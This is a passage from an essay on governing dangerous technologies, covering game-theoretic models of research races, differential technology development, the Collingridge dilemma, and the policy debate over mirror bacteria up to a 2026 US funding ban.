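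The excuse that a discovery would have come anyway fails altogether when someone adds to the number of builders instead of taking a job that someone else would have filled. Suppose three laboratories are looking for the same discovery, and each would take 60 years on average if it worked alone. If each has a constant chance of success per year, the three together take 20 years on average. A fourth laboratory reduces this to 15 years, so its founder brings the discovery forward by five years on average, even though it would have come without her. If one of the original three closed and nobody replaced it, the average wait would rise to 30 years. With 20 laboratories and the same average wait of 20 years, one closure would add only about a year.

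Founders of new laboratories often say that they will be more careful than their rivals. Suppose each of the three existing laboratories has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it makes the discovery first, and a new one has a 10 percent chance. If all four are equally likely to be first, the new laboratory lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 percent. But suppose it also brings the discovery forward by five years, leaving the world less time to prepare. Whether the lower risk is worth the lost time depends on what people would do with those years, and on whether the older laboratories hurry in response to the new competitor.

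Some people argue that if a technology will be developed anyway, we should stop debating whether to develop it and discuss how to use it well. Practical Ethics' *But it will happen anyway* objects that predicting something does not tell us whether it is wrong. If the technology is only moderately wrong, softening its effects may be the better strategy, since a futile campaign against it could let worse things happen. If it is deeply wrong, that pragmatism may itself be a moral compromise. The post finds a better argument in the fact that people often condemned new technologies that almost everyone now accepts, which is a reason to be less sure of our own objections. This is a good reason for humility about contested technologies, but a weak one for a technology that could kill a large share of humanity, because there the disagreement is mostly about facts.

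### When belief decides the outcome

So far each person has taken the behaviour of others as given. But often each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A simple game shows how believing that a technology is inevitable can make it so.

You and a rival each decide whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to you, and the rival's payoffs mirror yours.

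| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You build | 3 | 1 |

Both sides do best if neither builds. But the worst outcome for you is to hold back while your rival builds, so your choice depends on how much you trust the rival. Let *q* be the probability you give to the rival's holding back. Your expected payoff from holding back is 4*q*. From building, it is

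3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Holding back is the better choice when 4*q* is greater than 1 + 2*q*, that is, when *q*, the chance that the other side holds back, is above 50 percent. If each side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back, neither builds, and if each thinks the chance is lower than that, both build. Either way, each side's expectation about the other turns out to be correct. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

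Suppose an influential expert announces that the technology is inevitable, and each side's estimate of *q* falls from 60 to 40 percent. Both sides now build, even though the technology itself hasn't changed. The expert will seem to have been right, and nobody will be able to show that restraint would have lasted without the announcement. MIT Technology Review's warning about prophets of inevitability applies to this case.

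The 50 percent threshold depends on these payoffs, which policy can change. If a good defence raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, holding back would be the better choice whenever *q* was above a third. Reducing the payoff for building alone from 3 to 2 would have the same effect. Restraint is harder with more rivals. If any one of ten independent rivals can spoil it, each would have to be more than 93 percent likely to hold back for the chance that all ten do to exceed 50 percent.

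If the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building now gives you 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. You gain 1 by building whatever the rival does, so both sides build and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help, because you do better by building even if you are certain the rival will hold back.

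In a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty can stop the technology, though the fatalist is right that promises and goodwill will not. Building always gains you 1, so any penalty greater than 1 that reliably falls on whoever builds makes holding back the better choice, whatever you expect others to do. But it is hard to find someone able to impose such a penalty.

### Which game do real races resemble?

Whether holding back is pointless depends mainly on how much a lone builder gains. In Bostrom's example of a safe first strike, a power that alone built the weapon could disarm its rival, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom remarks that such a weapon would be much less alarming if the two powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. If Finland alone built the weapon, it would gain little that it wanted from being able to disarm Sweden.

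A technology that endangers whoever builds it is closer to a stag hunt, or even easier to avoid, provided the builders recognize the danger, which they may not. Suppose one side is confident that its own version will be safe and values building alone at 5, while the other is more worried and values it at 3. The confident side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. The worried side would hold back with a partner it could trust, but it knows its rival will build, so it builds too. One confident side is therefore enough to start a race between two parties, and evidence about the danger can do more to prevent it than appeals for trust.

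Past cases of restraint include some that look like each game. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry after civilian governments replaced military ones, as we would expect in a stag hunt when each side comes to trust the other more. South Korea and Taiwan look more like states whose payoffs changed. American protection made it less dangerous to go without the bomb, and under American pressure they stood to lose more by building one. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had little to lose by waiting seven months.

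The Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany surrendered, fits neither game well. By then its scientists had nearly finished, the government had spent the money, and the war with Japan was still going on. A game in which each side chooses once leaves out this momentum. It also leaves out repetition, which can make restraint easier. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades can start with small steps and stop if the other side cheats, as long as no single act of cheating is decisive.

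Most real races probably lie somewhere between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and the participants often disagree about the payoffs. That uncertainty makes claims of inevitability more harmful. Such claims change nothing in a pure prisoner's dilemma, but if there is a fair chance that the race is a stag hunt, they can destroy the trust that would have stopped it.

### Treating catastrophe as fated

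The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, comes close to the opposite view, that believing a catastrophe is inevitable can help us avoid it. He thinks the main obstacle to prevention is that people cannot believe in a disaster even when the evidence is plain. He cites Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist.

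Dupuy argues that acting today never seems absolutely urgent because we imagine the future as a set of branches, some of which avoid the catastrophe. He proposes that we instead treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, look back from it, and ask what we could have done. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of one of his books, reports that he wants us to regard catastrophes as "ineluctable" and to predict them "so that they will not come true".

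His model is the biblical prophet Jonah, whom God sends to announce the destruction of Nineveh. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah runs away because he foresees that the people will repent, God will spare them, and his prophecy will turn out false. That is what happens when he finally delivers it. Dupuy also applies the idea to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has worked because people regard nuclear war as their fate and not merely as one possibility.

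An obvious objection is that the prediction undermines itself, because preparing can't prevent a catastrophe that is really fixed. Dupuy invented his theory of time largely to escape this problem, but the practical insight doesn't depend on that theory. President Kennedy alarmed people by forecasting 15 or 20 nuclear powers without claiming that they were inevitable. A warning that disaster will come *unless* we act is consistent and can be just as frightening.

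It is harder to say when such prophecies lead to action and when they lead to despair, but the game suggests an answer. Fatalists about discovery say that your rival will build, which lowers *q* and makes you more likely to build. Dupuy's prophet says that building will end in ruin. If both sides believe this, the payoffs for building fall, whether one side builds or both do. Suppose they fall to 0, the payoff for holding back alone. Then nobody gains by building, and holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold back too. A prophet of doom can therefore help if people fear the technology more than they fear their rivals, but makes the race worse by persuading them that the other side is certain to build and will profit from it.

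The evidence for Dupuy's method is weak. The example of Jonah comes from a story, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 has many possible explanations, including luck.

### Changing the order of arrival

Even if every technology will eventually arrive, we may still be able to influence which comes first. Bostrom, who introduced the principle of differential technology development, recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that protect against them. He points out that this is compatible with technological determinism. Even if both are bound to arrive, a vaccine that comes before the pathogen does more good than one that comes after it. If protection cannot come first, a shorter delay is still better than a longer one.

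Bostrom gives other reasons why the timing of a discovery matters. Societies may gradually become better at handling dangerous inventions, in which case a later discovery would be safer. Many black balls may be hard to use at first. For several years after its discovery, a biological weapon might require specialized equipment and trained scientists, so laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by screening their staff. People could use those years to set up more lasting controls before the method became easy enough for anyone to use. Even if devastation were unavoidable, he says, many of us would prefer it to happen after we and the people we love are dead.

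His clearest example of a technology to avoid is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might use less energy and a smaller plant. It could make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would weaken one of the main barriers to making a bomb. He would rather see faster work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Following a 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, he describes the strategy as using the ways in which technologies reduce one another's risks, by changing when each arrives. There are several ways for one technology to make another less dangerous:

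- A safety technology modifies the dangerous one. Permissive action links, for example, are coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.
- A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is and reduces the damage, as antivirals do.
- A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can replace coal.

The history of the locks shows why starting early is best. The American government ordered them in the 1960s, but the military resented them and took years to install them properly, and some officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety measures often do little if engineers add them late.

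Solar power is his best example of success. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by 89 percent, so early buyers and subsidies can bring forward the date when a substitute beats the technology it is meant to replace. Cryptographers are trying something similar. Large quantum computers could break most of today's encryption, so companies and governments are introducing methods designed to resist them before such computers exist.

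Speeding up protective technologies also has a political advantage over banning dangerous ones, because researchers resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. The unilateralist's curse helps here too, since one willing funder among many can be enough to get a protective technology started.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 that he calls "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, among other things. He wants to accelerate technologies that favour defenders, such as better protection against airborne disease and more secure software, preferably ones that do not require a powerful central authority. This appeals to people who fear that governments would abuse any power to stop dangerous research, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that defence can win.

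That assumption may be false. Bostrom says that differential development cannot by itself solve a vulnerability if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even when both sides have the best possible technology. Nielsen thinks tiny machines that copy themselves and are easy to make could plausibly pose such a danger. He notes that uncontrolled replication has transformed the Earth at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

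Protective technologies can also be dangerous. Scientists have proposed vaccines that spread from animal to animal, which could stop a disease before it reached people, but anything designed to spread is a biosecurity risk. Sandberg thinks the strategy is most reliable when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on whether it has worked. It is less reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. Funders also have to recognize the danger in time to fund protection against it.

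### A race between two rates

A simple model shows how much changing the speed of each side can achieve. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives at a constant rate *a* per year, and adequate governance, including any protective technology it depends on, arrives at a constant rate *b*. The average waiting times are then 1/*a* and 1/*b* years. The chance that neither has arrived by year *t* is e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*). To find the chance that governance comes first, we multiply this by *b* and add it up over all years, which gives

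*b*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose the danger takes 20 years on average to arrive and governance takes 30. Governance then comes first with probability (1/30)/(1/20 + 1/30), or 40 percent. Halving the rate at which the danger arrives raises this to 57 percent, and so does doubling the rate for governance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

The two improvements differ in value if civilization can survive for a while after the danger arrives. The last column of this table gives the average number of years the danger exists without governance, counting zero when governance comes first.

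| | Average wait for danger | Average wait for governance | Chance governance is first | Average years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 years | 30 years | 40% | 18 |
| Danger half as fast | 40 years | 30 years | 57% | 13 |
| Governance twice as fast | 20 years | 15 years | 57% | 6 |
| Both half as fast | 40 years | 60 years | 40% | 36 |
| Both twice as fast | 10 years | 15 years | 40% | 9 |

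If governance develops twice as fast, the world is exposed for about half as long as it would be if the danger developed half as fast, because governance also arrives sooner when the danger comes first. Slowing both equally only delays them, without changing which comes first.

In the same model, a five-year pause in all work on the danger would raise the chance that governance comes first from 40 to 49 percent, provided work on governance continued. A ten-year pause would raise it to 57 percent, about as much as permanently halving the danger's rate. But if governance work also stopped because the pause made everyone feel safe, the chance would stay at 40 percent, and the pause would only delay both the danger and governance.

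The three laboratories from earlier fit this model, because together they take 20 years on average to make the discovery. If one closes and nobody replaces it, the average wait becomes 30 years and governance has an even chance of coming first. If a fourth opens instead, the chance falls to 33 percent. When there are few builders, one builder's decision to stay out can matter a great deal, even though the discovery remains certain.

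These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes constant rates, so ten years of fruitless work bring neither side any closer to success, which is unrealistic for most research. If the dates were fixed, with the danger arriving in exactly 20 years and governance in exactly 30, delaying the danger by five years would not change the order, while delaying it by eleven would ensure that governance came first. The model also treats the two rates as independent. In practice, a frightening discovery may speed up governance, and strict governance may slow discovery. Finally, the model assumes that there is only one danger and that governance, once in place, works and lasts. If there were ten dangers, each with a separate race, a 57 percent chance of winning each race would give less than a 0.5 percent chance of winning all ten.

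### What delay costs

Delaying research delays its benefits as well as its dangers, and Clancy has tried to estimate the size of both. In his report, he asks whether a year of science is worth having if it brings closer what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

He starts with a parent who could delay science by a year. Her child will be born just as the time of perils begins, and everyone alive then will have an extra chance *d* of dying each year. Without the delay, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2*dU*, where *U* is the value of one life. The benefits of science spread slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that a year of science makes a lifetime about 0.125 percent better through higher income and 0.261 percent better through longer life. The costs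 and benefits are equal when

2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a value for *d* of about 0.2 percent a year. If the extra risk is higher than that, the parent should delay science, and if it is lower, she should not.

The full model adds population growth, economic growth and realistic delays. Clancy assumes that new science takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus would cross borders within weeks or months. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. He measures the return on science by comparing a dollar spent on it with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

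| Assumption | Extra risk of death per year | Return on science |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 times |
| Subject experts | 0.0385% | 239 times |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 |

The experts' figure amounts to an extra pandemic every two and a half years, each as deadly as covid-19 was in 2021. Even so, the extra deaths offset only about 28 percent of the benefits of science. On these numbers, a general pause would be a serious mistake.

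The table leaves out the possibility that a virus ends civilization, and including it could reverse the result. The experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, one version of the model favours not accelerating science if we value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, we would have to value the distant future enormously to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and his preferred estimate of the return on science is about 70 times. Only 14 of the forecasters were experts in biosecurity, so neither set of numbers is a firm basis for policy.

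Clancy's model covers science as a whole, but most proposals for restraint concern a single field. Adapting his figures roughly, if one field produced all of the danger, delaying it for a year would be worthwhile if it supplied less than about 28 percent of the benefits of science by the experts' estimates, or less than about 1.5 percent by the superforecasters'. Most of the narrow research that people have proposed to restrict, such as experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible, probably falls below the first limit, and much of it may fall below the second. The calculation ignores the risk of extinction, which would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that we can separate the dangerous field from the rest of science, which von Neumann thought nobody could do for long.

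Some economists have argued for going faster. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but it can also shorten the dangerous period by making people rich enough to protect themselves sooner. Similarly, in the last row of the two-rate table, doubling both rates halves the average period of exposure from 18 years to nine. This helps if the danger does its damage gradually. If it destroys civilization as soon as it arrives, the chance of survival is still 40 percent, and any disaster comes sooner.

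## Can a danger be known early enough to govern it?

People have to recognize that a field is dangerous before they can delay it or fund protection against it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, thought this recognition usually comes too late, and his explanation has become the standard starting point for work on governing new technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but that people do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Firms have by then invested in the technology and customers have adjusted their lives to it, so both have reasons to resist control.

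Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who cite the dilemma stop there. Collingridge also proposed ways to live with it. He put little faith in better forecasting and wanted decisions that are cheap to correct. When the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, which he called its control cost, was unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake would then waste less money. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

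He also described how a forecast can hide a mistake. Energy planners who fear shortages build extra power stations. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more. Demand then rises as the planners predicted, so nobody learns whether a smaller or more varied system would have been enough.

This advice suits technologies whose early mistakes do limited damage, but it is much less useful if the first mistake is catastrophic. Collingridge also thought, however, that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps, which would rule out some dangerous projects altogether. He preferred small, decentralized technologies, but Sandberg found that bans work best on technologies that need large, expensive and visible facilities. A society that followed Collingridge could reverse its ordinary mistakes more easily but would find it harder to stop a determined minority.

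According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, the record since 1980 refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators can limit the pollution without knowing much about the engine. Regulators have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organizations run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article finds that risks from research itself have been easier to manage than many others. Risks are harder to manage when the harm works through an unfamiliar mechanism, depends on how people respond, or comes from a broad and vaguely defined capability.

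Even in the easy cases, regulation usually lags behind and then catches up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this as success only if there is no sudden or irreversible collapse in nature before the rules catch up. With a black ball, regulators would have no chance to catch up.

Sometimes people know about a danger in time and ignore it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that many experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, but that the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and according to Genus and Stirling, his findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Because the warning came so early, ignorance, which is Collingridge's first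 difficulty, cannot explain most of the delay.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers and policy researchers use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of governance to fall behind technology. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give four causes. Developers know more about their products than regulators do. Technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments, so they attract many of the best people. Groups that benefit from existing rules lobby to keep them, which slows new policies, especially experimental ones. Governments also need to anticipate a technology's effects before it becomes hard to change, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

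Perfect forecasts would remove only the last of these causes. Regulators would still be short of staff and face lobbying. The proposed remedies therefore have to both improve foresight and get someone to act on it.

### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

In anticipatory governance, the people who fund, carry out and regulate research explore several possible futures for a technology while it is still being developed, rather than trying to predict which one will happen. Responsible innovation makes this part of research programmes. Its supporters ask researchers to think through unintended effects, invite outsiders into the discussion, question their own motives, and change the direction or speed of the work in response.

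Research funders have been the main users of these ideas. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, and the United States used similar ideas in its national nanotechnology programme. In 2026, GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, brought together scientists, diplomats, companies and philanthropists for an "anticipatory situation room" (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

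There is little evidence that any of this changes which technologies get built. Genus and Stirling report that public consultations have often been marginal, because funders and firms make the important commitments earlier and elsewhere. They add that European programmes tend to start with a technology that already has powerful backers and then look for problems it might solve. The founders of formal technology assessment, an older practice, hoped it would inform decisions about risk in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that it rarely did, and that it often became little more than a procedural requirement.

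These methods seem to do better when the people looking ahead can also stop the work, as the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could. A public consultation cannot stop the work unless a funder agrees beforehand to be bound by the result, and it does not reach anyone who works in secret.

### Rules that wait for a warning sign

Another approach is to agree now on a rule that takes effect only when a stated warning sign appears. This postpones the burden of control until there is more evidence, and the parties may find it easier to agree while the benefits of breaking the rule are still far off.

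The main advantage of agreeing on a rule before the warning sign appears is speed. Suppose a rule takes five years to negotiate and one year to put into effect, and the sign appears three years before the danger. Governments that start negotiating when they see the sign will be three years late, while governments that have already agreed on the rule will have two years to spare. The approach fails if the sign comes less than a year before the danger, if the parties can argue about whether it has appeared, or if the people who see it first have a reason to hide it.

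In biology, the philosophers and scientists John Evans, Craig Callender, Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs and Gregory Kaebnick proposed a mild version in 2025, in which researchers would agree on points at which to stop and think before going further. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, calls this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it gives too little attention to people who want to cause a catastrophe. That objection applies to most research triggers, because outsiders usually learn of a milestone when somebody publishes it.

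A rule can instead forbid something until a condition is met, as the 2015 summit's statement on embryo editing did. The difference matters most when warning signs are unreliable. If nobody notices a sign of danger, work can go ahead under a rule that relies on that sign, but not under one that requires proof of safety first.

Neither kind of rule has much of a track record with catastrophic technologies. The embryo-editing norm that He Jiankui broke had no enforcement mechanism of its own.

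### A map of possible technologies

A warning sign is useful only if someone knows what danger it indicates. Ćirković objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as random and wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance. Otherwise, he argues, governments can only wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then police its use.

The map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show the inventions a player needs before attempting others. Researchers would first work out how technologies depend on one another, then assess the risks along each branch, and finally decide what to do about the worst ones. Ćirković thinks the first two steps are worthwhile even if nobody bans anything. These steps could draw on exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build. He also points to existing methods that combine expert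 surveys, patent analysis and simulation to rank technologies. Researchers have applied one of these methods to the aerospace industry.

Ćirković considers the objection that a map linking present knowledge to future technologies is too complex to draw. If nobody has predicted a technology so far, its links to present knowledge are probably weak and indirect. Some dangers also depend on how societies react, which is even harder to model. Ćirković answers that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought we would never learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 von Neumann concluded that computers had nearly reached their limits. Ćirković therefore places the burden of proof on the sceptics.

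These examples weaken his case at least as much as they support it. Wright and von Neumann were among the people best placed to predict the future of aeroplanes and computers, and they got it wrong, so a committee is unlikely to predict where every field is going.

A partial map is a more reasonable aim. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and Ćirković notes that the book inspired Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction 19 years later. Wells had identified the kind of danger, which helped one physicist recognize it early, though he could not have told a government which experiments to watch. A partial map could direct attention to a few branches of research, but it would still miss dangers that depend on undiscovered science, like the fire on Nielsen's magnesium planet.

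### Would the map itself be dangerous?

A good map of dangerous technologies would be an information hazard, because an attacker could use it to choose which lines of research to explore. It might also start a race if one government read it and assumed its rivals had done the same. Even a map without technical instructions could do some harm by confirming that a weapon is possible, since people try harder to solve a problem once they know it has a solution.

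Secrecy is the natural response, but it prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes in the map of dangers, and laboratories from avoiding dangers they haven't been told about. It is also hard to persuade sceptics of a danger without describing it, as Szilard would have found in Bostrom's easy nukes example.

Whether to publish a warning about a dangerous technology depends largely on who is most likely to build it. If only a few advanced laboratories could build it, and they mean no harm, a warning mostly reaches people who would otherwise have gone ahead by mistake. If thousands of people could build it cheaply, the warning may reach some of the few who would do so to cause harm. A compromise is to publish the broad reasons for concern and restrict the details, but this works only if those reasons do not reveal the method.

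### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, for example, and its DNA twists to the right. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

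In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They also published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists expected a mirror bacterium to escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail against it too. It would find less to eat, but a sufficiently robust one might still thrive, and they compared it to an invasive species with no natural enemies.

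The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the group estimated the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would need major advances and large investment. Several of the group's members had once considered creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after studying the risks. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research plans.

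UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* (2024), from the Ukrainian news agency, reports that a group of scientists said nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group asked funders to refuse such projects but wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. In slides presented to the US National Academies, members of the group said that countermeasures against a mirror bacterium are feasible but would probably not prevent widespread harm.

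Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and at a National Academies workshop that considered how to govern the technical milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium. In a brief summarized by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged that mirror molecules pose a low risk and self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high one. The board called for clear red lines and suggested a global forum to set them. The Carnegie Endowment convened an international group to recommend policies for preventing mirror life. BBC Science Focus reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports several of these efforts, warned at the end of 2025 that other research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create.

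#### The disagreements

Some of the disagreement is about the biology. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to the regional news site KZ24, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). Nobody can settle this by observing a mirror organism, since whether to make one is itself in dispute. The 2024 paper called for studying the risks in ways that bring nobody closer to creating one.

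Scientists also disagree about how much of the surrounding research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, asked in a *Nature* commentary in September 2025 whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post from the same week, describes scientists preparing for meetings about where to draw the red lines. Most of the expected medical benefits come from the molecules, so a ban on complete organisms would sacrifice very few of them, while a ban on the molecules or the tools for making them could sacrifice many more. Gérard Escher of GESDA warned in 2026 that public stories about mirror biology went further than the science supported, and preferred a few narrow red lines to a broad framework meant to cover every danger.

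People also disagree about what foresight is for. In October 2025, more than 125 people attended a workshop at Arizona State University's Washington centre. The organizers wrote in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) that the discussion was about how governance could develop alongside the science, not whether such work should ever take place. Researchers at the policy institute RAND reject that approach in *Mirror Life* (2026). They argue that watching a technology develop and managing its harms as they appear cannot work here, because containment may be impossible once a viable mirror organism exists.

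RAND also thinks there are few reliable warning signs, so rules that adapt to the evidence would give little protection. Its report, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on shared risk assessments and restraint. RAND considers secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026), Parker, Crawford and colleagues at RAND give guidance on explaining the danger to others.

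RAND has the better argument if its premise about irreversible harm is right. Milestones may still help slow well-meaning laboratories, which publish their progress, but they are a poor defence against a secret programme.

#### A binding rule

The first binding rule came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in one of several listed ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category, as the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

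The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Researchers and institutions that break it could lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The policy covers work abroad that American agencies fund. But because it is a condition of funding, it does not stop a private company that takes no federal money or a laboratory that another government supports.

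The rule came 19 months after the warning, when mirror life was probably still a decade or more away, so government was ahead of the technology. Several things made that easier. The danger works through biology that scientists already study. No industry depended on mirror organisms, and BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to make one, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The rule was also a small addition to a policy aimed mainly at research on viruses and other pathogens, which the president had ordered officials in May 2025 to restrict. A danger that came with a profitable product, or with a military advantage that rivals could see, would be harder to govern in advance.

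### The case against acting early

Early warnings are often wrong. In 2000 Joy wrote that the last chance to control self-replicating technologies was fast approaching. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to him, agreed that his questions were important but doubted that his framing of the debate was the most useful one. More than 25 years later, no self-replicating machine has escaped. Joy gave no firm date, so his warning may only have been early, but a government that had banned nanotechnology because of it would have given up a great deal by now.

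When real dangers are rare, false alarms are common even if the assessors are good. Suppose 10 out of 200 proposed technologies are catastrophic, and a review flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 catastrophic technologies and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Banning all 28 is still worthwhile if preventing one catastrophe is worth more than about twice the benefits of a typical harmless technology. If only 1 in 1,000 technologies is catastrophic, the same review will produce about 111 false alarms for each real one, and preventing a catastrophe would have to be worth more than about 111 times those benefits. A danger to civilization may meet that threshold, but most of the risks that regulators deal with do not.

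Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the truth, or how accurate a real review would be. The calculation also assumes that bans are complete and permanent. A ban on only the most dangerous application loses fewer benefits, and most proposals on mirror life are for narrow bans like this.

Nuclear power shows the harm a mistaken alarm could do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the eventual death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, mostly from projected cancers. It compares this with an estimated 13,200 Americans who died in 2010 alone from breathing pollution from coal-fired power stations. Ćirković blames unwise political and cultural decisions in the 1970s and 1980s for the lack of cheap nuclear power today. If fear of reactors kept coal plants open, it probably killed far more people than reactors have. But nuclear power has a good record partly because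 that fear led people to demand several layers of protection. When a precaution succeeds, it is hard to tell whether it was needed, because a prevented danger looks much like one that never existed.

Critics of the American policy make the same complaint about lost benefits. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts say that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This is a serious objection to the rules on pathogens, which scientists study to develop vaccines and treatments. It is a much weaker objection to the footnote on mirror organisms, because none exist yet, so nobody needs a treatment for one.

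Early rules can also protect established firms and laboratories from newcomers. The American policy requires institutions to review all their life sciences research, appoint a responsible official and train their researchers every year. This costs a small university more per project than a large one, which can spread the expense over hundreds of projects. Established organizations also tend to supply the experts who write the rules, and Collingridge thought such experts were usually too optimistic about the technologies their employers favoured. Waiting does not avoid this problem, because producers have more money and more to lose once a technology is in wide use, as the long use of leaded petrol suggests.

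Collingridge's advice about technologies can also apply to the rules that govern them. A narrow rule with an expiry date is easy to drop if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It also helps if the rule allows research that could show whether it is needed, as the American guidelines on recombinant DNA did and the taboo on geoengineering largely did not.

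## Which treaties came before the technology?

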